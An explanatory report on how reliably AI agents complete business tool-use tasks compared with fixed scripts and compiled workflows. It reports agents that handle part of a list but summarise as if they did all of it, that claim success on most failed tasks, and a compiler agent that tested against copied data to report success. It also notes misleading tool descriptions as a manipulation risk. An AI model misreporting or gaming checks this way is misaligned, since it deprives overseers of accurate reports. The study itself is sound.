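| Calls no tool | 36.0% of failures | MCP-Atlas |
| Stops after part of the task | 25.8% of failures | MCP-Atlas |
| Passes wrong arguments | 14.2% of failures | MCP-Atlas |
| Chooses wrongly among similar endpoints | 19.5% of tasks on this skill | APIFlow-Bench |
| Doesn't recover from an error | 10.7% of tasks on this skill | APIFlow-Bench |
| Breaks a business rule | 0.46 to 1.26 times per task | AutomationBench-AA |

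Surprisingly, failing to call any tool ranks first, even though every MCP-Atlas task requires one. Other researchers have found that models also call tools needlessly for easy arithmetic, so models seem to be bad at judging when a tool would help. But the 36% average gives equal weight to all models, including old and weak ones such as GPT-4o, which passed only 7.2% of the tasks.

Models have improved more at calling tools than at understanding tasks and finishing them. In January, tool-use errors such as missing calls and wrong arguments caused 68.5% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, and 47.5% of those of Opus 4.5. As a share of all tasks, these failures were 66% for Gemini and 18% for Opus. The gap was smaller for misunderstandings of the task, which include stopping early, at 22% for Gemini and 14% for Opus.

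These categories overlap. Bandi and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the abstract of a research paper and some figures from the user's advertising campaigns. It found the abstract. For the campaigns, it searched a store of notes that held only information about construction companies, then told the user that the data was unavailable. The data was in Notion, a document program the agent could also access. This failure could count as choosing the wrong tool, giving up too soon or failing to recover from an unsuccessful search. A language model assigned the categories and agreed with the majority of human judges 78% of the time.

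On harder office work, poor tool selection explains few of the failures. Shepard and Salimans gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same tasks with three sets of tools. It completed 9.6% of the tasks when it had to search for API endpoints, 12.8% when it searched Zapier's own, more readable tool descriptions, and 14.3% when it received only the tools each task needed.

Shepard and Salimans found that agents often looked for data in the obvious place, such as the customer database, and gave up when it was in a spreadsheet. The agents also paraphrased text they were instructed to use exactly. Given a list of 12 emails or eight sales leads, they handled some and then wrote a summary as if they had handled them all. Such an agent might check 17 of the 20 people on the travel-budget list and report that everyone else was within the limit.

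Worse, the agents usually didn't report that they had failed. Opus 4.7 claimed success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. APIFlow-Bench gives agents tools for asking a question or reporting that they are stuck, but the agents used these tools in only seven of 219 failures on the 20-part chains.

An agent can also do all the work correctly but report it wrongly. In 169 of those 219 failures, the final data was right and only the answer was wrong or incomplete. Two of the nine environments produced 167 of these cases, so the problem seems specific to certain kinds of task. A company might fix it by having the harness read the result from the database instead of asking the model to restate it.

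Business rules are a separate problem, because an agent can finish the job and still break one. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), published in July, reported that every model tested broke rules, from about once every two tasks for Gemini 3.5 Flash to more than once per task for Qwen3.7 Plus. Some small models have since recorded almost no violations, presumably because they changed very little data. A low violation rate is useful only alongside a high completion rate. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon was completing 94% of the objectives but scored 77.8%, apparently because broken rules lowered its score by about 16 points.

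Misleading tool descriptions are a risk that these tests mostly leave out. Agents choose tools by reading their descriptions, and researchers have raised selection accuracy just by rewording them. A dishonest or careless supplier could therefore write a description that draws calls meant for another tool. A script avoids this risk because a programmer has already chosen the tool. Agents that pick from public catalogues are the most exposed, and a company can reduce the risk by approving each tool and its description beforehand.

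### What the scores mean for replacing scripts

Few of these tests include a scripted baseline, so most measure how often agents succeed but not whether a script would have done better. For a request that nobody has scripted, scripted tool calls have a success rate of zero, so an agent that succeeds half the time is an improvement if someone can easily spot the failures.

Failures are harder to spot when agents mistakenly report success. Suppose an agent completes 54% of difficult office tasks, about the best overall score reported in November, and wrongly claims success in 72% of the rest, as Opus 4.7 did in April. Then 38% of the tasks it reports as finished would be failures. Newer models may report failures more accurately, but a company would have to check the data before relying on an agent's report.

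To replace a script, an agent has to be right almost every time. If an agent prepares a monthly report correctly 98% of the time and its failures are random, it has a 22% chance of getting at least one report wrong in a year. Results on APIFlow-Bench suggest that many routine tasks may be safer than this, since a leading model that solves a task once usually solves it again. A company can measure the agent's reliability by running it repeatedly on the company's own task before retiring the script.

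Two checks that researchers made for other purposes resemble a scripted baseline. In one, Wan and colleagues replayed fixed sequences of calls to confirm that their tasks were solvable, and the sequences passed on 465 of the 467 tasks. No model came near that, but the comparison is unfair to the models because the sequences came from solutions prepared for those exact tasks. The check shows that a fixed sequence works when someone already knows the task, but it doesn't test what happens when the task changes.

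Shepard and Salimans did something similar with written hints that named the endpoints to call and gave clues about the arguments without supplying their values. Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on the benchmark without hints, but small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100% with them. The small models could evidently carry out most of the steps once a person had worked them out and described them in words rather than code.

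## Where do fixed scripts still win, and who should write them?

Once someone has worked out the steps of a task, code can carry them out without a model choosing each one. A script makes the same calls in the same order on every run and costs almost nothing to run, and a reviewer can read each step before it touches real data. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but an agent built on it still has to work through the whole task every time.

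*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with agents on 120 data-analysis tasks, such as plotting a website's user numbers if they had fallen by more than 10%. Each task was run three times with a plain agent, an agent given written instructions for that kind of task, and a program that followed fixed steps and called a model only at marked points. All three used Claude Haiku 4.5.

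| | Agent | Agent with instructions | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Same tool calls as in the first run | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| Input tokens per run | 21,986 | 23,138 | 321 |
| Time per run | 4.3 s | 4.4 s | 1.5 s |

Some of the agent's mistakes were ones that code doesn't make, such as adding up a list of daily visits incorrectly. When the researchers combined several requests into one, the agent with instructions was right only about 23% of the time, while the programs were always right. But Haiku is a small model, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 had written the programs, so part of the programs' advantage is that a strong model did the planning once. A leading model as the agent would probably have made fewer mistakes, but it would have cost more.

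### Companies that put rules back

The best-documented case is Salesforce, whose Agentforce product lets companies build agents for work such as customer service. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) describes Agent Script, a programming language that Salesforce introduced in October 2025 to allow "more determinism and more control". The Information later reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models.

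Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing at Salesforce, said, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Her reasons were that models are inherently random and tend to ignore specific instructions. Some of Salesforce's agents also lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions.

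Salesforce denies that it has lost trust in the models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan quotes Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, who said that models reason less consistently as processes get more complex and that 90% consistency "is not okay" in finance or healthcare. His example was the recruitment company Adecco, whose agents can chat naturally with job candidates but must follow an exact process when deciding who qualifies. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) likewise presents the fixed rules as progress, because a business can't risk inventing a financial transaction.

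Both accounts describe the same change, in which the model handles the conversation and code carries out the critical actions. They are weak evidence of how often agents fail, because Salesforce sells the rules as well as the agents, and the accounts give few figures beyond chief executive Marc Benioff's claim of about 93% accuracy.

In *Is AI Doing Less & Less?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) describes a smaller reversal. He first gave every task to a model, which proceeded confidently but not always accurately. Six months later, 65% of the steps in his 14 workflows ran as ordinary code.

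Other companies combine the two by design. *Minions*, from the payments company Stripe, describes coding agents that alternate between open-ended steps, such as implementing a change, and fixed ones, such as running code checks and submitting the result. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that these agents were proposing over a thousand code changes a week and that people reviewed all of them.

Forrester's *The Flowchart Is Dead — Long Live The Flowchart* argues that fixed flowcharts still dominate in finance operations, supply chains and customer service, though the case for them is weakening in coding and research. The firm attributes this to agents gaining independence first where someone can verify their output. A programmer can test an agent's code before using it, but when a customer-service agent promises the wrong refund, the customer has already heard it. Companies have more reason to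 fix the steps in advance where nobody can check the result in time.

### Having the model write the script

Models can now write scripts too, although comparisons between scripts and agents usually assume that a programmer has to. In a feature Anthropic released in late 2025, the model writes code that calls the tools, the harness runs it, and only the final output returns to the model.

For the travel-budget question, Claude writes much the same script as the programmer did, but Claude's requests everyone's expenses at the same time. Claude then sees only the two or three people who overspent, not the 2,000 expense lines, and the harness doesn't have to call Claude again after every tool result.

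On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose modestly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. Anthropic expects less benefit when a task needs only one tool call, or when the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

The travel-budget question can fall into that second category. Anthropic's sample code doesn't check currencies, so it would mishandle euros just as the programmer's script does. Moving the arithmetic into code prevents addition errors, but it also keeps the model from detecting anything odd in the data. The model could avoid this by reading a few expense lines before writing the code, or by making the code stop at any unfamiliar currency.

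This approach handles the contractors better. The model still reads the manager's request, so it can write different code when the request changes. But it also rewrites the code every quarter even when the request hasn't changed, which costs money and may produce a slightly different program each time.

### Compiling recorded runs

An obvious improvement is to keep the code. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) starts from traces, records of an agent's successful runs. A second agent, the compiler, reads several traces of the same kind of task and writes a reusable workflow with three types of step.

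- **EXECUTE** runs code, such as a tool call or a calculation, without a model.
- **DECIDE** asks a model one question with a limited set of answers. The software running the workflow rejects any other answer.
- **GENERATE** has a model produce something open-ended, such as a message to the user. This text can't determine which step comes next.

One test request was "Move my wake-up phone alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the rest." In the compiled workflow, EXECUTE steps log in, list the alarms, calculate the new time and change the settings. One DECIDE step identifies the type of alarm, and another determines whether to move it earlier or later. A DECIDE step can also take its options from live data. In a music task, for example, the model chose from the genres in the database.

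The traces are the compiler's only description of the task. It also gets the rules for writing workflows and a simulated environment that holds only the traced examples. It runs its workflow there, compares the resulting data with the traces, and repairs the workflow until the two match.

Early versions could pass this check without doing the task properly. One compiler run copied the musicians' details from the traces, tested the workflow against its own copy and reported success. Another workflow made all the right changes but never signaled that the task was finished. The researchers fixed both problems by adding general rules to the compiler's instructions, so people still had to specify what counts as a finished task.

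The researchers tested the method in AppWorld, the simulation of nine everyday apps, on three kinds of task: following musicians of a given genre who had enough followers, moving alarms, and removing songs by release year. The compiler worked from 46 traces, and they kept back 30 other examples for testing. The table gives average costs and median times.

| Task | Solved by workflow | Solved by agent | Workflow, per run | Agent, per run |
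|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians | 10/10 | 10/10 | $0.000023, 0.5 s | $0.002247, 46 s |
| Alarms | 10/10 | 9/10 | $0.000034, 0.6 s | $0.001573, 38 s |
| Songs | 10/10 | 10/10 | $0, 0.6 s | $0.004111, 62 s |

Across all 30 examples, the median workflow run was 98 times cheaper and 76 times faster than the median agent run. The song workflow had no model costs because code could extract the year and words such as "before" from the request. The test was too small to show that workflows are more accurate, since even a perfect score of 30 out of 30 is consistent with a true success rate of about 90%.

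Nearly all of the saving came from removing the agent's loop. The agent made about ten model calls per run and reread its growing history each time, so it used about 90,000 input tokens, compared with 452 for the workflow. Using the agent's larger model instead of a specialised one for the DECIDE steps made the workflow seven times more expensive, but it was still 20 times cheaper than the agent.

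Reusing the code was essential to keeping costs down. When García-Carrasco and colleagues put all the traces into a prompt and had a model write new code for every request, the model also solved all 30 examples, but each run cost three times as much as a run of the agent.

The compiler needed more than one trace for two of the three tasks. With a single trace, the workflows solved four of the ten alarm examples and two of the ten song examples. With three traces, they solved every example. One trace can't show whether "earlier" is part of the procedure or of that day's request. A compiler, like a programmer, can miss a variation it has never seen, but a company can supply more traces by letting the agent keep working.

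### When compiling pays for itself

Compiling costs money upfront and saves a little on every later run. The number of runs needed to break even is:

```
n = C / (a − r)
```

The workflow breaks even after n = C / (a − r) runs, where C is the cost of the traces and the compiling, a is the agent's cost per run, and r is the workflow's cost per run. For the task about musicians, n is 0.110 / (0.002247 − 0.000023), or 49.5, so the workflow recovers its initial cost by the 50th run.

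| Task | Traces and compiling | Saving per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians | $0.110 | $0.002224 | 50 |
| Alarms | $0.063 | $0.001539 | 41 |
| Songs | $0.126 | $0.004111 | 31 |

A company whose agent already does the task has the traces, so it pays only for compiling, which cost $0.070, $0.041 and $0.050 for the three workflows. They would break even after 32, 27 and 13 more runs, respectively.

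These figures leave out people's time. If somebody spends 15 minutes reviewing the workflow for musicians, at a cost of $15, C rises to $15.11 and the workflow needs about 6,800 runs to break even. If each agent run cost 30 cents, it would break even after about 50 runs. When agent runs cost a fraction of a cent, speed and consistency are therefore better reasons to compile than price.

The evidence comes from only three kinds of recurring task in one simulated environment. Each had six to eight instructions, and every instruction in the test also appeared in the traces, so the workflows had to handle new users and data but not new kinds of request. The researchers also matched each request to the right workflow in advance. A real product would need a component to do this matching and a plan for requests that fit no workflow.

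### When a case doesn't fit

Three other systems from 2026 also turn successful runs into reusable programs, but they respond differently to unexpected events. The programs in the Haiku comparison came from one of them, FlashScript. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes the second, a workflow compiler, and *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes the third, a system for agents that operate software through its screen.

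| System | What it stores | What happens when a case doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| FlashScript | A program with model calls at fixed points | The program asks a model for the missing value |
| TraceCompiler | A workflow with a few open choices | The workflow stops and passes the case on |
| PreAct | A sequence of screen checks and actions | The agent takes over from the current screen |

In one FlashScript example, an analyst updates a workbook of rental listings with a separate sheet for each city. The program stores the fact that "LA" means the Los Angeles sheet. If a request contains a name it hasn't stored, a model chooses from the existing sheets. The program can therefore handle a new name, but not a new kind of task. Sabouri and colleagues plan to send uncovered parts of a request to an agent, but haven't built this yet. Their programs solved all 108 new examples of the kinds of request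 they were written for. As in the AppWorld tests, programs written from a single run did worse on new examples. Giving the coding agent the general form of the request, with blanks for the details that change, fixed the problem.

TraceCompiler is more cautious, treating a call as dependent on an earlier one only if it uses a value that only the earlier call could have supplied. On a task that requests money through the payment app Venmo, it reduced 34 recorded calls to 11. El Yadouni and Li then left out each of the three examples in turn and tested the workflow on it. The workflow passed every check on two of them. In the third, the recipient was not among the user's Venmo friends, and neither of the other examples had included a search of the phone's contacts. The workflow stopped without requesting any money. Overall, it passed 15 of the 21 checks, with some help from hand-written code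 that interpreted the requests.

TraceCompiler also did not compile a task that changed a music playlist, because the traces didn't show whether the agent had added or removed the songs. Requests that match no workflow go to a general agent. El Yadouni and Li have not tested how accurately the system matches requests to workflows, or measured the cost of compiling.

PreAct checks the screen before each action, and if an expected button or field is missing, it returns control to the agent. Its replays ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent. The step-by-step checks added less than one solved task out of 15, which is too small a gain to be sure of. The gain may have been small because the tests contained few surprises.

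Testing each program before storing it mattered more, because some programs ran to the end without achieving anything. One filled in a new contact's details and pressed Save, but no contact appeared. When PreAct stored only programs that passed a fresh trial, it solved 1.2 more of the 15 phone tasks on the second attempt than on the first, but when it stored every program, it solved 1.4 fewer.

The trial takes longer than the original task and repeats the task's actions, which is harmless in a simulation but could send a real payment twice. On website tasks, most programs failed the trial, and PreAct matched a simpler record-and-replay system only after Li let the agent solve those tasks again from the beginning. Stored programs didn't help with unfamiliar tasks and may have made results slightly worse.

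These fallbacks run only when a check fails, and the travel-budget script has no check that a euro expense would fail. The person or model writing the script has to work out what must be true for the answer to be valid. Here, all the amounts must be in dollars, so the script should hand any expense in another currency to an agent or a person. That check would also catch pounds and yen, which a rule for converting euros would miss.

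### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can read a script and list the tools it may call, their order and the source of each argument. They can also test every branch and see exactly what changed between two versions. TraceCompiler also records the evidence for each dependency, including the value that one call passed to the next.

A reviewer can read an agent's tool descriptions, examine logs of its past runs and measure how often it chose correctly, but still cannot be certain what it will do with the next request. A DECIDE step falls between a fixed script and an agent, because the reviewer can see every possible answer and its consequences but not which answer the model will give.

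Writing out the steps of a task can expose a mistake even when the result is correct. In one of Sabouri and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to compare percentage growth but compared totals instead. Both methods gave the same answer that time, so the test counted the run as correct. The instructions based on that run repeated the mistake, and the agent's accuracy on this kind of task was 67% with them, compared with 87% without. The coding agent that turned the same run into a program noticed the mistake while planning and corrected it. But people can still miss a mistake when they read a script, even one that is visible in a few lines of code, as the currency mistake was.

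Developers can also encourage agents to choose tools whose work people can check. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, gave each tool a cost that was higher if the tool was unreliable or hard to debug. A calculator cost 2, a simple statistical classifier 7, a neural-network classifier 20, and asking a language model directly 30. The cost of running code depended on its length:

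```
cost = √(lines of code) × number of packages (at least 1)
```

Nine lines therefore have a cost of 3 if they use one package and 6 if they use two. The model generated up to four plans, added up the cost of each and chose the lowest-cost plan that it predicted would be accurate. For a question about whether a conference would select a paper for a talk, it chose the simple classifier instead of the neural network. A reviewer could then see how much each factor had contributed to the prediction.

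Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 13 kinds of question. The plans were at least as easy to inspect as before in 61 of the 65 combinations. Preferring simple tools left performance similar or better in 48 combinations but lowered it in the other 17. The method also uses extra tokens, and the tests involved older models such as GPT-4 Turbo. Its main limitation is that, although the chosen tool is easier to inspect, a model following a prompt still makes the choice.

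### Choosing for a particular task

The break-even formula can include the cost of mistakes. If the agent makes an error in a share e_a of runs, the script makes one in a share e_s, and each error costs L, the formula becomes:

```
n = C / ((a + e_a × L) − (r + e_s × L))
```

Suppose that compiling and reviewing the travel-budget script costs $15.11, each run saves about $0.002 in model costs, and a missed overspend costs the company $50. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and the script never is, each run of the script saves about $1.00, nearly all of it from avoided errors. The script then breaks even after 16 runs, compared with 6,800 if only model costs are counted.

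Whether the script is worth having then depends on how often the task recurs. A single department that asks the question once a quarter would need four years to reach 16 runs, and an unmaintained script may well break before then. A company with 20 departments would reach 16 runs in the first quarter. For a question that comes up only a few times, it makes more sense for the agent to write temporary code.

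Varied requests can reverse this result. If contractors, new currencies and other exceptions make the script wrong 5% of the time, it costs about $1.50 more per run than the agent and never pays for itself, however often it runs. The script can still save money if checks pass unusual cases to the agent and most cases are ordinary. If nearly every request is different, the company is better off with the agent alone.

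When an error would be very expensive or impossible to undo, the company can script just the dangerous step. An agent could find the contractors' records and work out which limits apply. A script could then recalculate each total and hold back every warning letter until a manager approves it.
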